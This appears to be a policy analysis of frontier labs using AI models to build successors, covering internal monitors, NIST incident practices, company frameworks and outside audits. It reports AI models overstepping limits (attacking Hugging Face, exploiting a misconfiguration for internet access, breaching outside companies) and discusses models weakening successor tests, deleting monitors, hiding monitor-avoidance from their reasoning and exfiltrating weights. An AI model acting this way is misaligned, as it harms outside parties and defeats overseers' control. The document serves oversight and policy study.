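The share of code also doesn't show who decides what to build. Anthropic published a better measure in September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rates research tasks on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

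This supervision rarely involves a person watching each step. About 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time. A monitor checks every action before it runs, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions from August. The system also flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends around 50 of them to people. Anthropic reports 100% coverage, which means every action goes through the monitor, but the monitor may still miss bad ones.

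Claude also reviews all proposed code changes. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past incidents, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them, which human engineers had missed. That makes it a useful second check, but if one Claude model writes the code and another reviews it, both may overlook the same problems. The codebase presumably includes software that trains, tests and monitors models, so Anthropic also has to stop a model from weakening the tests its successor must pass.

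METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much this work speeds up Anthropic's progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, so outsiders cannot check how long it could last.

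### Why do product standards apply so late?

ETSI's testing requirement covers models that a developer releases, but a company may never release a model that its staff use every day. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. An assessor can later test how the finished product behaves, but can't learn from those tests what the previous model contributed to it.

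Because this loop is slower, experts can spend two weeks testing a frozen internal model that, unlike Composer, does not change during the test. But outsiders usually have no right to test a model that is not on sale.

A model may have had wide access for months before a product standard applies to it. Once OpenAI approves a model for internal use, its staff can connect it to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

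California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties such as those under the AI Act, and is separate from the company's voluntary safety framework. Anthropic has a similar compliance document, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin says it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

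### The incident practices of October 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In September, another OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration during training and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

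On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such events. The National Law Review calls them the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on reducing the risks of AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI is the US government's new term for AI) as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or ability to oversee the agent. The limits can be implicit. If a company told an agent to speed up training and the agent deleted a monitor to do so, that could count as an incident even if no written rule protected the monitor.

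The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker causes through misleading text or a backdoor, because the agencies treat these as instructed. This exclusion is hard to apply to a model with an inherited flaw, because the same behaviour would be a control incident if it came from reward hacking but not if an attacker had planted it in the training data. Investigators may need weeks to find out which happened, so the company should contain the model the same way in both cases.

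| Stage | Practices | Recommendations most relevant to successor models |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Restrict ways for an agent to relaunch itself or plant code for later; watch for copied weights and unmonitored use of the model |
| Detect | 3–4 | Monitor the model, harness, host computer and network; keep agents away from monitors and logs |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve weights and checkpoints; check key facts with people and with models from another family; pause similar agents |
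| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified weights and harness code; confirm that monitoring and shutdown work before restarting |
| Report | 8–10 | Inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Copied weights deserve this attention because a copy on another computer would keep running after the company shut down the original. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but in August it said its monitoring was designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry about 4 gigabytes in 35 seconds. In 30 minutes it could carry 225 gigabytes, enough for four copies of a model with 27 billion weights. The most capable models are probably much larger, but a company should still block the connection in advance instead of relying on a fast shutdown.

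The agencies recommend that a company check before restarting whether its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes.

The agencies also recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce a model's unwanted behaviour nor make it harder to detect. For example, if trainers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned avoiding a monitor, it might learn to leave out the mention and still avoid the monitor.

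Rebuilding an agent leaves its earlier work on a successor in place. If the agent wrote training code for three weeks before an incident, the company would need a record of that code to decide whether to roll the successor back to an earlier checkpoint too.

The practices have also drawn criticism for neglecting the victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga points out that four AI companies disclosed about 30 incidents between July and October. About half reached an outside party, such as Hugging Face or Australia's Medicare portal. None of the affected organisations were training agents, so they fall outside the document's main audience.

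The agencies do tell AI companies to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, but a notice can arrive too late to be useful. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. An organisation that keeps logs for the typical 90 days would then have had six days to save the evidence. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, and by then logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted.

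Another objection in the article is that the recommended monitoring leaves out accounts and access tokens, which agents use to reach other organisations' systems. Later guidance may help. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to cover incidents involving autonomous agents more widely.

### How the companies' own frameworks compare

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat AI-driven AI research as a possible danger before release, but they control it at different points.

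| Company | How its framework treats AI-driven research | Check on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular risk reports; executives, the board and the company's trust can veto big capability advances | An experimental 14-day wait before a new frontier model does capabilities research |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement is one of three tracked areas of risk | A safety review before staff use a model for practical work |
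| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | Capability levels for accelerating and automating AI research | Safety reviews extend to large internal deployments of models at those levels |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists self-improvement alongside biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity. Models with "High" capability need safeguards before deployment. For "Critical" capability, the *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. One of its two signs that self-improvement has reached Critical is that a generation's worth of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

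At about twice its earlier speed, Anthropic's progress would be far below that fivefold mark. Yet Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Two companies could therefore speed up by the same amount and classify the risk differently.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds safety reviews at fixed points. A model starts in research, where it has no live internet access, then moves to staff use and finally to release. It must pass a review before each move, including before it gains broad access to the company's systems, and OpenAI evaluates the safeguards as well as the model. However, OpenAI uses models inside the research sandbox, so a model might contribute to a successor before its first review. OpenAI itself decides whether a model moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review these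 decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal the company is still working towards. OpenAI is also trying to build an automated AI researcher while keeping people involved, according to its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

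Anthropic's framework is more flexible, since the company can later change most of what it commits to in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Critics also object that Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable.

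In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and would try the 14-day wait. The wait is long enough for a two-week expert test, but it would be more useful if Anthropic also specified which test results would extend it.

The delays may not slow progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

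### What outside evaluators found

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against people's intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR examined Anthropic's reasoning. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

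The low rating is weak reassurance for a company that uses each model to build a more capable one, because the main reason for the rating weakens with each generation. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could not have known this, which is a strong argument for giving outside evaluators confidential access.

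### The White House accord and the case for binding rules

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to apply.

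OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. The assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk to researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

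This is far more access than a product assessor normally gets, but it has limits. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

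The case for binding rules is that a company can rewrite a voluntary framework when it becomes inconvenient, and a company that waits while its rivals continue may lose its lead. Amodei proposes laws on risk assessment, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and the pace of development. One proposal would limit the speed of self-improvement by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also thinks voluntary frameworks may eventually need to become mandatory standards, as Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

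Opponents reply that such laws would entrench the largest companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). China's *Global Times* had also complained of "regulatory monopolies" after Amodei's first essay on the subject, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Companies of any size have to pay for audits and evaluators, which large companies can afford more easily than start-ups, and established companies may help write requirements that suit them.

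The objection is strongest against rules that every developer must follow and weaker against a waiting period for much stronger models, which would mostly hold back the leading companies and give their rivals time to catch up. Lawmakers could also limit the expensive duties to developers of the most capable models. They would still have to identify those models, and the companies they would be regulating hold much of the information needed to do so.
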